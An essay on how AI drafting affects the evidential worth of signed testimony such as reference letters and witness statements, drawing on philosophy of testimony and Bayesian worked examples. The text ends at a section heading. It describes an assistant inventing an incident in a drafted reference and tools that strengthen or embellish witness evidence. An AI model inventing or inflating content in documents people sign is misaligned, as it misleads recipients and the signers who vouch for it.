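# AI drafting and the evidential worth of personal testimony and vouching

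## Testimony, vouching and the ways AI drafts enter them

In philosophy, testimony is a person's telling others that something is so, offered as a reason to believe it. It isn't limited to courtrooms. Under the definition in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*, it happens whenever one person tells another something. Much of it is written and signed, as in reference letters for jobs and university places, character references, apologies and witness statements. People now ask AI assistants to write these documents and then sign the result. The recipient, the person or body that reads the statement and relies on it, usually sees only the finished text and the name of the signer, the person in whose name the statement is made. How much the text is still worth to the recipient depends on what the recipient was relying on, which differs between a plain report,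 a recommendation and a sworn account.

### What the recipient relies on

Philosophers disagree about what counts as testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives an influential definition by C. A. J. Coady. On this definition, a statement is testimony if it is evidence and the speaker offers it as evidence, if the speaker has the competence, authority or credentials to state the matter truly, and if it is addressed to people who need evidence on an open question. Critics reply that someone wildly unreliable on a subject can still testify about it, even though their words are not evidence. Peter Graham's looser definition requires only that the speaker offer the statement as evidence on a question they believe to be open, and intend the audience to think them competent, whether or not they are. This definition suits signed documents better,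 because a reference can be testimony and still be worthless as evidence.

Someone who believes a plain report relies on the speaker's knowledge and sincerity. Maitra and Nolan (2008), in *Why Take Our Word For It?*, distinguish whether a teller is likely to know what they are talking about from whether they are likely to pass on what they know rather than whatever is convenient. A teller can be sincere without knowledge, like an honest fool, or knowledgeable without sincerity, like a well-informed liar. Believing an apology depends almost entirely on trusting the signer's sincerity, since only the signer is in a position to know whether the regret is real.

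Vouching is testimony in favour of a person or claim in which the speaker stakes their own reputation. In *Trusting on Another's Say-So*, Paterson (2022) says that a voucher asserts from personal dealings with someone, rather than from a file of facts about them, that they may be trusted in some matter. Nobody can therefore properly vouch for a stranger, or for a recent acquaintance on the strength of a mutual friend's report. The voucher also commits to suffer a penalty in proportion to the listener's losses if the trust proves misplaced. Paterson contrasts this with a guarantee, such as a toaster manufacturer's promise to compensate the buyer. A voucher promises no compensation but puts up something closer to collateral, which may be money, a friendship or a good name.

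Paterson confines vouching to people and other agents, while in ordinary usage someone can also vouch for a claim. In both cases, the person vouching has a personal stake. A referee writing to a committee of strangers mostly stakes their reputation, and rarely states this in the letter. The committee therefore relies on the referee's judgement, formed over months or years of dealings with the person, and on the referee's willingness to answer for it later, as well as on the facts in the letter.

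An attestation is a formal signed statement that something is true, often with a penalty for falsehood. One example is the witness statement in English civil courts, which normally stands as the witness's main evidence at trial. The Witness Evidence Working Group's *Factual Witness Evidence in Trials Before the Business & Property Courts* (2019) sets out the rules. The statement must separate what the witness knows from what they have learned elsewhere, and must give the source of the latter. The witness must also declare a belief that the contents are true. The law fixes the penalty for falsehood in advance, whereas vouching leaves it vague. Anyone who makes a false statement without an honest belief in its truth risks proceedings for contempt of court.

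That declaration covers belief in the contents, not who wrote the sentences. Under a separate rule, the statement should be in the witness's own words "if practicable".

### Signing other people's words

The rule exists because witnesses often sign words they did not write. In *Giving evidence as a witness of fact in the civil courts*, a law firm's guide, Lowery explains that the solicitor prepares the first draft and any later ones, and the witness comments and then signs. The judge in *Gestmin SGPS Sa v Credit Suisse (UK) Ltd and Another* (2013) described the same practice as usual, and added that the lawyer drafting the statement is inevitably conscious of what matters to the case. Lord Woolf had already criticised witness statements in 1996, calling them "an elaborate, costly branch of legal drafting" in the report on civil justice quoted at the start of Trusts and Estates' *Witness statements*.

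The Witness Evidence Working Group reported that this drafting turns a witness's nuanced account into a simpler and firmer one over successive drafts. Witnesses sign an "aspirational" version of what they may be able to recall. Two statements appear to contradict each other starkly, but at trial the conflict shrinks to a marginal difference of perspective. Retelling the story for each draft may also corrupt the memory itself. The group did not compare signed statements with first accounts, so its report can't establish how often this happens, but it draws on the experience of judges and practitioners who regularly watch witnesses defend such statements under cross-examination.

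Reference letters have a similar history, with less supervision. Everitt (2013), in *Why MBAs are writing their own recommendation letters*, reported a survey of 377 business-school applicants, 38% of whom said recommenders had asked them to write their own letters. A year later, Poets&Quants (2014) put the figure at 36% of 815 applicants, with 9% saying all their recommenders had asked. Both surveys counted requests, not letters sent. One admissions consultant summed up the arrangement as "You write it, and I'll sign it." Everitt describes one applicant who drafted a letter for a supervisor who was not fluent in English and who then approved it. Other applicants wrote, signed and sent the letters themselves, so the supposed signers had not testified to anything.

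Schools disagreed about whether applicants should draft their own references. Stanford told applicants that this was improper even if the recommender asked for it. But in 2014 MIT's Sloan School of Management openly asked candidates to write a recommendation for themselves, alongside two from other people (Byrne, 2014, *MIT Asks Applicants To Write Own Recs*).

In academic medicine, Thomas, Romero and colleagues (2020), in *Perspectives and Practical Advice About Writing Your Own Letter of Recommendation*, defend having trainees draft their own letters. A busy department head may know a trainee's results and little else, while the trainee has the dates and details. But they advise the trainee to leave the last paragraph unfinished, because there the referee confirms that the trainee is strong and ranks the trainee against peers. This is a sensible limit, because the referee can check facts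 the trainee supplies, but a trainee who writes the assessment is doing the referee's vouching. *Ten simple rules for writing compelling recommendation letters* is stricter and recommends that referees ask for a list of bullet points instead of a draft, since a ghostwritten letter can lack the referee's own voice.

More ordinary kinds of help drew less attention, such as a secretary turning a few dictated remarks into a page, a hired ghostwriter, or a template with a gap for the name. Signing someone else's words is therefore an old practice, and it was never harmless.

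### Five kinds of help

Hancock, Naaman and Levy (2020) named the newer practice in *AI-Mediated Communication*, defining it as communication between people in which a computational agent modifies, augments or generates messages on a communicator's behalf to achieve some goal. The definition covers a letter that an assistant drafts and a person sends, but not a chat with a voice assistant, because the assistant represents nobody else.

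A supervisor who has known a student for two years might agree to recommend him for a doctoral programme. She gives an AI assistant three true facts: he ran the group's weekly seminar for a year, he found an error in a published dataset, and he finished his thesis on time. The assistant returns a fluent page that includes all three facts and an invented incident, in which a laboratory freezer failed one night and the student stayed until morning to save his colleagues' samples. The story is typical of such letters and fits what she thinks of him.

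An assistant could have helped her in any of five ways, which run from the slightest to the most far-reaching.

| Help | What the assistant does | Where the content comes from | Nearest older practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Correcting spelling | Fixes errors in the supervisor's own letter | The signer | A proofreader |
| 2. Rephrasing | Rewrites her sentences | The signer, though the emphasis may shift | An editor, or a solicitor polishing a draft |
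| 3. Drafting from the signer's own notes | Turns her three facts into a letter | The signer | A secretary working from dictated remarks |
| 4. Drafting from material the candidate supplied | Turns the student's CV or bullet points into a letter in her voice | The candidate | The letter a candidate drafts for signature |
| 5. Supplying content that nobody gave | Adds the freezer | Nobody | A ghostwriter's invention |

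The scale builds on a dimension that Hancock and colleagues call magnitude, the extent of the changes AI makes to a message, which runs from spelling corrections to wholly new messages. In *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*, Farooq, Khan and Raza (2026) applied a comparable measure to interviews with teachers in Pakistan. They coded each teacher's position on a task as no AI, ideas or checking only, a draft that the teacher edits or reviews, or near-final assistance. Both measures track how much of the work the machine does, which is too coarse for testimony. A letter from the supervisor's notes, a letter from the student's CV and a letter with an imaginary freezer may all contain no sentence that the supervisor wrote, but a committee would have quite different reasons to believe them.

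Even rephrasing can change what a witness or referee has said. The Civil Justice Council's *The Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), a consultation on English civil procedure, lists rephrasing together with altering, embellishing, strengthening and diluting a witness's evidence. If a supervisor writes in a reference that a student "found an error" and an AI assistant changes this to "uncovered a serious flaw", she ends up making a larger claim than she meant to.

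The scale also describes what happened to the text, which may not be what the signer asked for. The supervisor wanted a draft from her notes and received one with content that nobody had supplied. Suppose she skims the page and signs it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out Jennifer Lackey's distinction between two senses of testimony. A person testifies in the speaker's sense when she reasonably intends her words to convey some information, and in the hearer's sense when her hearer reasonably takes them to convey it. The committee reasonably takes the letter to report a night with a broken freezer, so the supervisor has testified to it in the hearer's sense. She has not testified to it in the speaker's sense because she never noticed the sentence, though if she had noticed it and left it in, she would have lied.

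Invented detail like this is the clearest departure from the older practices. A candidate who inflates his own letter knows he is doing it, and a solicitor who strengthens a statement has usually started from something the witness said. But the freezer got into the letter without anyone meaning to deceive. Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council consultation highlights concerns over use of AI* reports that lawyers have told the Civil Justice Council of a related fear, that AI tools may "reshape, embellish or otherwise influence evidence". The report gives no figure for how often this happens.

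AI has also reduced the work of writing a letter. Recommenders hand letters back to candidates because writing them is tedious, "kind of like jury duty" as one consultant told Everitt. The candidate then had to spend an evening on the letter, whereas an AI assistant drafts it in seconds. A referee who would once have declined to write for a student she barely remembered, or would have sent three flat lines, can now send a full, warm page.

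Referees could always reuse a letter, and the common recommendation form promoted by GMAC (2026), the business schools' admissions council, lets them prepare one set of answers and adapt it lightly for each school. With an assistant, a referee can produce a different, fully worked letter for each of fifty students with little effort. Many signers also use the same few systems, so any bias in those systems will appear across their letters. Hancock and colleagues cite an early study of suggested replies in text messaging, which found the suggestions overly positive. A similar bias would further inflate reference letters, which already tend to be too positive.

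Hidden help with drafting is only partly new. Christopher asked "Who's going to know?" years before a chatbot could have helped. Hancock and colleagues observed in 2020 that people commonly did not disclose AI's part in a message, and that the other party presumably assumed the sender had written it. Undisclosed assistance, meaning AI help the recipient doesn't know about, differs from the older kind because no second person has to be involved. The referee knows when a candidate has drafted the letter, and judges expect solicitors to draft witness statements, which one of the court guides provides for. A supervisor who drafts a letter alone with an AI assistant has no one with her who might tell the committee, or who might have asked before she signed which freezer the letter meant.

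### Two accounts of why testimony supports belief

Philosophers give two main accounts of why the committee has reason to believe what the supervisor signs. On the evidential view, a statement supports belief because it is a reliable sign of the truth. The committee reasons that the statement is probably true, given that this person made it in these circumstances.

On the assurance view, a statement supports belief because the speaker takes responsibility to the hearer for its truth. Richard Moran argues in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) that the speaker makes the utterance a reason to believe by openly assuming this responsibility, and that this reason differs in kind from ordinary evidence.

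## The evidential view: what a drafted letter still shows

David Hume gave the evidential view its classic form in *Of Miracles*, the tenth section of the *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). Hume argued that people believe witnesses because of past experience, just as they expect better weather in June than in December. Nothing in a report guarantees its truth, but over many cases listeners have observed "the usual conformity of facts to the reports of witnesses". Reports tend to match the facts because people remember fairly well, are mostly inclined to tell the truth, and feel shame when caught lying.

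For Hume, the support that experience gives a report depends on how regularly that kind of report has gone together with a particular kind of fact. An admissions committee has learned what reference letters are worth by reading letters that people wrote and seeing how the candidates turned out. It may have no comparable record for letters that an AI assistant drafted. Hume describes an Indian prince who had known only warm weather and refused to believe the first reports of frost. The prince reasoned correctly from his experience to a false conclusion. A committee could go wrong in the same way if it reads a warm, detailed letter exactly as it did in 2015.

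General experience of letters is also a poor guide to one particular supervisor. Elizabeth Fricker (*Against Gullibility*, 1994) defends what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls local reductionism, the position that a hearer needs non-testimonial reasons to think that this speaker is reliable on this occasion. Reliability also varies with the subject. A supervisor may report reliably on whether her student ran the weekly seminar but be a poor judge of whether he will make a good colleague.

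Non-reductionists, who follow Thomas Reid, think this demands too much. They allow a hearer to believe what people say until some reason for doubt turns up. This dispute matters less for drafted letters, because a committee that knows AI drafts can contain invented incidents already has a reason for doubt. On either view, it needs some grounds for trusting the letter.

Must the supervisor at least believe what she signs? In *Learning From Words*, Jennifer Lackey argues that, strictly speaking, people learn from one another's words, not beliefs. Her best-known case is Stella, a creationist schoolteacher who has read the textbooks and tells her pupils that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. Stella doesn't believe it, but her pupils seem to come to know it. Critics reply that someone earlier in the chain did know it, namely whoever informed the textbooks.

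That reply helps with the supervisor's letter. The sentence about the seminar comes from her own memory, even if the machine wrote every word of it, while the invented freezer incident has no such source. She might come to believe the incident happened when she rereads the letter a year later, but that would not make the sentence describing it better evidence. Some philosophers deny that text from a language model is testimony, but a defender of the evidential view can leave that open, since things that aren't testimony, such as footprints, can also be evidence.

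Edward Craig distinguished an informant, who tells people things, from a mere source of information, from which they can work things out. MacBain (2004), in *Epistemic Analysis and the Possibility of Good Informants*, explains that Craig's good informant must believe the right answer to the question and have some property that inquirers can detect and that goes along with being right. She also cooperates with the inquirer and understands why the inquirer wants to know. A supervisor who writes her own letter is both an informant and a source. She tells the committee about the seminar, and the committee also works out things she didn't set out to tell it, such as how well she knows the student and the limits of her enthusiasm. Careful, specific prose has long served as one of Craig's detectable properties, but an AI assistant can produce the same prose for a referee who knows nothing about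 the student.

### Facts, manner and signature

LibreTexts' *Testimony* uses a recommendation letter to illustrate the philosopher Gilbert Harman's idea that accepting someone's word is an inference to the best explanation. The reader considers who wrote the letter and in what circumstances, and asks what would best explain its contents. The candidate may really be good, or the writer may owe him a favour. AI drafting adds another possible explanation, that the AI assistant writes a similar letter for every candidate.

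A letter gives evidence through the facts in it, how it is written, and the signer's decision to sign. The five kinds of help affect these differently, so how much the new explanation weakens the evidence depends on which of the three the committee is trying to explain.

| Help | Facts in the letter | Manner of writing | Decision to sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Correcting spelling | Unchanged | Almost unchanged | Unchanged |
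| 2. Rephrasing | Mostly unchanged, though claims may grow stronger | Weaker, since some word choices are the machine's | Unchanged if the signer rereads the text |
| 3. Drafting from the signer's own notes | As good as the notes | Mostly lost | Weaker, since agreeing now takes minutes |
| 4. Drafting from material the candidate supplied | As good as the signer's checking | Lost as a guide to the signer | Weaker, though the assessment now depends on it |
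| 5. Supplying content that nobody gave | Worthless where invented, doubtful elsewhere | Misleading, since vivid detail suggests close acquaintance | Worth little if the signer only skimmed |

Factual claims keep the most evidential value in a drafted letter. The committee can confirm with one email that the student ran the seminar, whoever wrote the sentence. If the student supplied the material, the supervisor has to confirm it, and she may check the dates but let through a flattering account of his part. An invented incident also makes the true claims around it less credible. If the committee learns that the freezer incident was invented and can't tell which other sentences came from the supervisor, it has to trust the claim about the seminar less too.

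Manner survives AI drafting less well. Hume, writing about spoken testimony, thought witnesses lose credit when they hesitate or insist too violently. The equivalent signs in a letter are how precise the praise is, what the writer dwells on, and a faint reluctance around topics the writer would rather avoid. Rephrasing alone can remove much of this evidence, but it may have been worth less than readers supposed. One objection to local reductionism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia sets it out, is that people are not very good at telling when testimony is false, and committees that prided themselves on inferring what a writer really thought may have been guessing.

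Some statements offer little evidence beyond the way they are written. Srivastava (2025), in *Large Language Models Threaten Language's Epistemic and Communicative Foundations*, gives the example of a judge reading a beautifully written letter of remorse that a system with no experience of remorse may have produced. The letter contains hardly any facts to check, so the judge had hoped to learn about the offender's state of mind from the effort put into it. An AI draft removes most of that evidence. A witness statement is at the other extreme, because its value lies almost wholly in its facts, and solicitors were already polishing the wording long before AI.

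A supervisor's decision to sign a letter carries information because she could have refused, but it carried more when she had to write the letter herself. A warm, specific page was easier to write about a student who had given her something to write about. That made it what economists call a costly signal, an act that is easier to perform when what it signals is true. With an assistant, the page takes the same few minutes for every student. Her reputation is still at stake, which Hume counted heavily, but he thought full assurance required both witnesses with "a great deal to lose" and facts so public that a lie would certainly come out. Few reference letters meet the second condition, because most are confidential and nobody is going to investigate a claim about a laboratory freezer.

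### A worked example

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites several Bayesian versions of the evidential view, which express the inference in numbers. The central quantity is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the prior odds of the claim by this ratio gives the new odds.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 400 people apply, of whom 120 (30%) are strong candidates and 280 are ordinary. Before AI, referees send a warm, specific letter for 60% of the strong candidates and 15% of the ordinary ones, which makes 72 letters for strong candidates and 42 for ordinary ones. A committee holding one of these 114 letters should think it 63% likely that the candidate is strong, up from 30%. Now suppose every referee uses an AI assistant, and they send warm, specific letters for 90%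 of the strong candidates and 70% of the ordinary ones. That makes 304 letters, of which 196 are for ordinary candidates.

| What the committee reads | Rate for strong candidates | Rate for ordinary candidates | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the candidate is strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm letter, no referee uses AI | 60% | 15% | 4.0 | 63% |
| Warm letter, every referee uses AI | 90% | 70% | 1.3 | 36% |
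| Warm letter, half use AI and nobody says who | 75% | 42.5% | 1.8 | 43% |
| Checkable incident, drafts never invent | 50% | 10% | 5.0 | 68% |
| Checkable incident, drafts sometimes invent | 55% | 19% | 2.9 | 55% |

When every referee uses AI, a warm letter raises the committee's estimate that a candidate is strong only slightly, from 30% to 36%. Lacking one hurts more than before, because the chance that a candidate without a warm letter is strong falls from about one in six under the old rates to one in eight under the new ones. Warm letters therefore become closer to a formality that harms only the candidates who lack one.

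The most realistic of the three cases is the one where half the referees use AI and nobody says who. The referees who use AI produce so many more warm letters that their drafts make up 152 of the 209 the committee receives, or 8 in every 11. The committee can't tell which letters were drafted with AI, so it has to treat each as worth the average, 43%. An honest letter that a supervisor wrote by hand would be worth 63% if the committee knew how she wrote it, so her student loses 20 points because other referees don't disclose their use of AI. Those referees' letters gain seven points, since an openly AI-drafted letter would be worth 36%. This pooling effect of undisclosed assistance gives the referees who could end it by disclosing a reason not to.

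The example assumes that referees who use AI have the same mix of students as those who don't. If referees with little to say use AI more often, the gap in evidential worth between handwritten and drafted letters widens, and an honest writer has more to lose from having a letter grouped with the drafted ones.

Srivastava argues more generally that doubt about who wrote texts can make people suspicious of genuine ones, and proposes measuring this doubt as "authorship entropy". This is Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty, −Σ *p* log *p*, summed over the possible authors of a text, where *p* is the probability that each wrote it, given the text. In the example, if the AI counts as a single author, the entropy of a warm letter is zero when no referee uses AI and about 0.85 bits when half of them do. But it falls back to zero when all of them do, which is when the letters are worth least.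 So although uncertainty about authorship explains why honest writers suffer, it can't measure how much evidence the letters contain.

Committees could also separate the pooled letters by recognising AI drafts themselves, which has become easier. Noichl (2026), in *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated*, recalls that detectors were extremely unreliable around three years earlier and judges the best of them fairly reliable now. Weinberg (2026), in *What the End of Anonymous Writing Means for Academia*, describes a preprint in which frontier models could often correctly classify a single text as written by a person or an AI. Suppose a detector flagged three in four of the AI drafts in the example and none of the honest writers' letters. A warm letter that passed would then yield 52%, which restores a little under half of what the honest writer had lost.

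AI detection helps readers assess a letter's manner but hardly helps them assess its facts. Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science's *The 2026 Pangram social justice misinformation wars* points out that the detector Pangram is designed to identify who put the words together, not who had the ideas. It could flag both a letter drafted from the supervisor's careful notes and one full of invented details about freezers, though the first is far better evidence.

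The committee can also avoid this problem by relying on checkable facts. Suppose letters report some checkable incident, such as an error found in a named dataset, for half of the strong candidates and a tenth of the ordinary ones. Whoever wrote the sentence, a report of such an incident raises the committee's probability that the candidate is strong from 30% to 68%, slightly more than the warm letter did before AI.

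This only works if drafts do not invent incidents. If assistants made one up for one in ten of the candidates who had none, the figure would drop from 68% to 55%. Even this low rate of invention lowers the figure so much because most candidates are ordinary and most ordinary candidates have no incident to report, so most of the invented incidents would be about them. The committee can undo this by checking the incidents. If it doesn't, the figure stays at 68% only as long as referees and their assistants behave as though incidents might be checked.

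### Who wrote it as evidence about evidence

Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, argued in 2026 that readers have good reason to care who wrote a text even when they can see all of it. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* includes long extracts from his argument. Schwitzgebel was explaining why philosophy journals should reject AI-written submissions and why he would rather not receive AI-written emails about philosophy, but the argument also applies to letters.

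The evidential view starts from the fact that readers have limited time and expertise. They can't fully assess every argument, so they need some indication of how good the evidence is. Expert authorship is one such indication, because an expert's choice of words responds to features of the subject that the expert may not be aware of noticing. Approving a machine's text afterwards is a poor substitute, because it is easy to let an approximate word stand once it is on the page. An expert who would have phrased the sentence differently may never realize it, because the alternative never came to mind.

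Schwitzgebel adds that the point holds even if the two texts are identical. In the worked example, the same warm letter supports 63% if it came from referees who write for themselves and 36% if it came from referees who all use an assistant. The figures differ because the two processes would produce that letter for an ordinary candidate at different rates.

The argument about reference letters does not need one of Schwitzgebel's premises, that human experts think "differently and better" than language models. A commenter on the article disputed both halves of that premise, and as a general claim about 2026 it is open to challenge. But even an assistant that might be a better philosopher and stylist than the supervisor would never have met her student. Her advantage is that she has known the student for two years, and her own choice of words is one way she conveys what she has learned to the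 committee.

There is some evidence that even fairly formal professional writing retains something personal of its author. In the preprint that Weinberg describes, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, named the writers of 56% of a set of private peer reviews from the text alone. This doesn't show that the personal element is informative about the work under review, and the models do better with people who already have a lot of writing online.

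Another commenter on Daily Nous said that before AI, they had assumed a difficult passage would make sense in the end and repay the effort, but they had no such confidence in text from Claude. The same problem arises with references. If a supervisor writes that a student "improves steadily when corrected", a committee may spend some minutes wondering what she meant, when she may have meant nothing by it if AI drafted the letter.

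The obvious reply to Schwitzgebel is that a text should be judged on its merits. Daniel Kodsi, editor of *The Philosophers' Magazine*, argues roughly this in a passage quoted in Inframethodology's *Why Scholars and Students Should Write Their Own Sentences and Paragraphs*, which puts first whether a piece of writing is true or useful. Schwitzgebel grants that an argument's soundness doesn't depend on who made it. The reply plainly works in mathematics. When Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in algebra, mathematicians began checking it as they would have checked a counterexample from anyone.

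They could do that because everything they needed was on the page. A committee reading a reference can confirm that the student found an error in a dataset, but not that he is the most promising student the supervisor has taught in a decade. That judgement rests on years of teaching the committee didn't see, and it asked for a reference because it couldn't make the judgement itself. The merits reply therefore works for the checkable facts in a letter but not for the assessment, which is usually the part the committee wanted.

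Other commenters objected that a journal's decision to publish is already such strong evidence of quality that it hardly matters who wrote the article. Even if that is true of journals, it doesn't apply to letters, because nobody reviews a reference before it arrives or corrects it afterwards. Inframethodology's answer to Kodsi is that academic publication exists to expose results to criticism from qualified peers, so that they can notice mistakes. A confidential letter goes to a handful of strangers, and the student, the one person who would recognise the freezer story as false, is usually not among them.

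There is little direct evidence for Schwitzgebel's claim about quality. Kenny Easwaran, a philosopher and journal editor, commented on Daily Nous' *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026) that he had suspected a dozen or so submissions of being AI-written, and that only one had seemed promising enough to send to a referee. He is not simply hostile to AI, since he accepts that a worthwhile paper could consist largely of AI text. But his count covers only papers whose prose aroused suspicion, so it misses the papers one would most like to know about, those written with skilful use of AI.

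### When help makes a letter better evidence

In the cases discussed so far, AI help leaves the evidence unchanged or makes it worse, but it can also make it better. MacBain notes that, on Craig's account, a good informant must be able to communicate with the inquirer as well as be right. Many people who know a candidate well can't do that in writing, or can't do it in the language the committee reads.

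A second supervisor might know her students as well as the first but write in halting English. Without help, she writes a warm, specific letter for only 20% of her strong students and 10% of her ordinary ones (these figures are again invented). Such a letter raises the committee's belief that the student is strong from 30% to 46%, but most of her strong students get a flat page that undersells them. Now suppose she dictates detailed notes in her own language, and an assistant turns them into a letter without adding anything. If her letters then come out warm and specific at the same rates as an articulate colleague's, 60% and 15%, each such letter raises the committee's belief to 63%. Her letters are more informative because the assistant helps her express differences between students that she had already seen.

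The same tool lowered the likelihood ratio in the earlier example because it made letters about different students more alike. A drafted letter's value as evidence depends on whether the differences between it and other letters come from the signer's knowledge. An assistant can preserve those differences if it works from a page of real observations, but not if it has only a name and a request for something positive.

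Many people who write in a second language already use this help. According to Weinberg's *AI Use in STEM and Philosophy Dissertations* (2026), Gross, Shvadron and Zhang studied the dissertations of nearly all recent science and engineering PhD graduates in the United States and found AI writing in 29% of those filed in 2026. It was more common among students from non-English-speaking backgrounds. These figures don't show whether readers learned more from the results. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (2026) defends job seekers who polish their applications with AI, arguing that the wealthy and privileged have long had such help. This argument about fairness also bears on evidence. If polish used to reflect who could afford an editor, then an employer who took it for ability was misreading it, and loses little information when everybody has it.

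The second supervisor, unlike her colleague, has to approve the draft in a language whose nuances she partly misses, so Schwitzgebel's warning about nodding along applies especially to her. She can confirm that her student found an error in a dataset, but she is less likely to notice if the draft makes the error sound more serious than it was.

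## The assurance view: standing behind words a machine wrote

The evidential view treats a reference much as a detective treats a footprint, as something that probably wouldn't be there if the claim were false. Angus Ross objected to this view in *Why Do We Believe What We Are Told?* (1986). In a passage that Maitra and Nolan quote, he points out that saying something is "a deliberate act under the speaker's conscious control", and that the hearer knows this. People trust what speakers deliberately tell them, even though a footprint left deliberately for the detective to find would be poor evidence.

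### Why telling someone is not like showing a photograph

Maitra and Nolan illustrate the puzzle with a barometer. A working barometer is evidence of the air pressure, but if someone is typing in the readings by hand, nobody can rely on them without knowing what that person is trying to do. Statements are like the typed readings, because a speaker always chooses what to state. Moran says that if a statement counts as evidence at all, it ought to count as "doctored evidence".

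Moran develops the point through Paul Grice's work on meaning, which contrasts a photograph with a drawing. A photograph of a woman in another man's arms would persuade her husband even if he found it lying in the street. A drawing of the same scene gives him no reason to believe anything unless he thinks the artist drew it to tell him something. Telling works like the drawing, because the speaker's intention is what makes the words a reason to believe. Such an intention would spoil the photograph as evidence if it had guided any retouching. The speaker gives what Ross calls a guarantee and Moran calls an assurance.

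But not every assurance is a good reason to believe. Schmitt, in *The Assurance View of Testimony*, reads Moran as holding a two-tier view. A speaker who gives an assurance gives the hearer some reason to believe, but whether that reason is good depends on the speaker's sincerity and on "his having discharged his epistemic responsibilities", which means roughly that he has taken proper care to find out whether what he says is true. A supervisor can therefore give the committee a reason just by signing, even if the reason is a bad one.

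Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, describes the same act as an invitation. Suppose a woman tells a man who seems to need the time that it's noon, and he sees no reason in this to believe it. Unless he merely doubts her watch, he has slighted her. He would have slighted nobody if he had overheard her telling someone else and dismissed it. On Hinchman's definition, a speaker tells a hearer something when she asserts it intending that his recognition of this intention will make a reason to believe it available to him, and he does recognise it. He gains that reason only by trusting her. Hinchman thinks that someone who believes a friend purely because of her track record is using her as a "truth-gauge", and that the evidential view treats everybody this way.

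People sometimes avoid giving an assurance. In one of Hinchman's examples, Stephen and Anna are on their way back from seeing her parents, and Stephen thinks Anna was cruel to her mother. He murmurs, as if to himself, that some of the remarks seemed a bit cruel. Anna now has evidence of what he thinks, but she can't demand that he justify it, because he never told her anything. Similarly, a speaker who says "don't take my word for it" and names a book to consult still asserts the claim but doesn't ask the hearer to trust him for it.

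A referee could withdraw her assurance by accident. If she adds to her letter that AI helped to prepare it and that the committee should verify the details, she may only mean to be open about the drafting, but the committee could fairly conclude that she isn't vouching for the letter's claims. She would be just as open, and her assurance would remain in place, if she wrote that an assistant drafted the letter and that she checked every claim in it.

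The main argument that assurance matters to knowledge, and not only to manners, concerns what happens when someone challenges a belief. In *Assurance views of testimony*, Nickel imagines a hearer whose friend Frost tells him that Shakespeare's diaries are not in the library. If a third person doubts this, the hearer doesn't have to search the library. He can say that Frost told him, and Frost then has to give the reasons. Philosophers call this passing the buck. Defenders of the assurance view say that the evidential view can't explain it, because someone who draws a conclusion from evidence has to defend the conclusion himself.

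### The eavesdropper and the unreliable speaker

In *Learning From Words*, Lackey poses a dilemma for the assurance view. Either the relation between speaker and hearer is special but has no bearing on whether the hearer's belief is true, or something does bear on its truth but isn't that relation. Her main example is eavesdroppers. In Maitra and Nolan's version, Dean tells Irene that redbacks, a venomous Australian spider, are very common in the area. Aaron, whom Dean dislikes and would rather not warn, is listening in. Dean has assured only Irene, yet Aaron seems to have exactly as much reason as she does to watch where he puts his hands.

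Benjamin McMyler, another defender of the assurance view, replies that Aaron can treat the remark as evidence but has no right to refer challenges to Dean. Krista Lawlor disagrees and says eavesdroppers have the same right as anyone else to challenge the speaker. Nickel cites empirical work by John Turri suggesting that people don't ordinarily grant eavesdroppers this right, but thinks privacy could explain the finding, since it is intrusive to question someone about a remark they made to somebody else.

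The dispute matters in practice because reference letters can reach people they weren't addressed to. Suppose the doctoral committee's copy of the supervisor's letter reaches an employer. The employer learns as much about the student as the committee did, which supports Lackey's objection. But the supervisor never told the employer anything, and she could reasonably decline to discuss the letter if the employer rang her. So Lackey seems right about what a reader may believe, and McMyler about whom the reader may hold to account.

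Reliability is a more serious problem. Nickel observes that a speaker's guarantee does nothing for the hearer if the speaker is lying, careless or incompetent. Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist and dean, turned out in 2011 to have based much of his work on fraudulent data. Colleagues and doctoral students had trusted his word about the data. He was highly trained, journals had vetted his papers, and he had a reputation to lose, so his assurances looked as reliable as anyone's. Nickel concludes that where standards are high, as in science, people need independent checks, so assurance plays a smaller part.

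Defenders don't claim that assurance is enough by itself. Moran puts the speaker's sincerity and care into his second tier. Hinchman compares trusting a speaker to trusting one's own memory. Someone who remembers eating cereal for breakfast doesn't first check that his memory is reliable, but he knows what he ate only if it is. Likewise, trust gives a hearer a reason only if the speaker is trustworthy on the subject and there is no contrary evidence that the hearer ought to have.

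Nickel draws on Hinchman's later papers to answer the objection that only reliability then matters. Suppose Henrik wants to know whether some leftovers are still safe to eat, and a device that reads Serena's mind reports that she believes they are. He can't safely conclude that they are, because her standards may be laxer than his, perhaps because he has just had food poisoning. If Serena tells him that they are safe, and takes his situation into account as people usually do, he has a claim fitted to his needs, which the device couldn't give him. The speaker's responsibility therefore includes fitting the claim to what the hearer needs. A supervisor may think her student ready for doctoral work by the standards of her own laboratory, but before telling a committee so, she has to consider what he will need for this programme.

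Maitra and Nolan propose a rival account that keeps much of this within the evidential view. On their staking view, tellers stake their reputations on what they say, and hearers recognize this and treat it as evidence. In a case they use to support it, Irene sends Dean down a supposed shortcut and they get hopelessly lost. "But Betsy told me" is a feeble excuse, though it becomes much better if Irene can add that Betsy has always given her good directions before. Maitra and Nolan argue that if Betsy's assurance had shifted the responsibility to Betsy, "But Betsy told me" should have at least partly excused Irene on its own. They anticipate Moran's reply that a speaker can take on this responsibility only if both speaker and hearer assume that the speaker is knowledgeable and reliable.

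The staking view is probably closest to how committees think. They give weight to a referee's name because a referee with a reputation to protect is more likely to have been careful. But a referee who signs without reading stakes as much as one who checks every line, and the committee can't tell them apart without asking what each of them did.

### What a signer has to do

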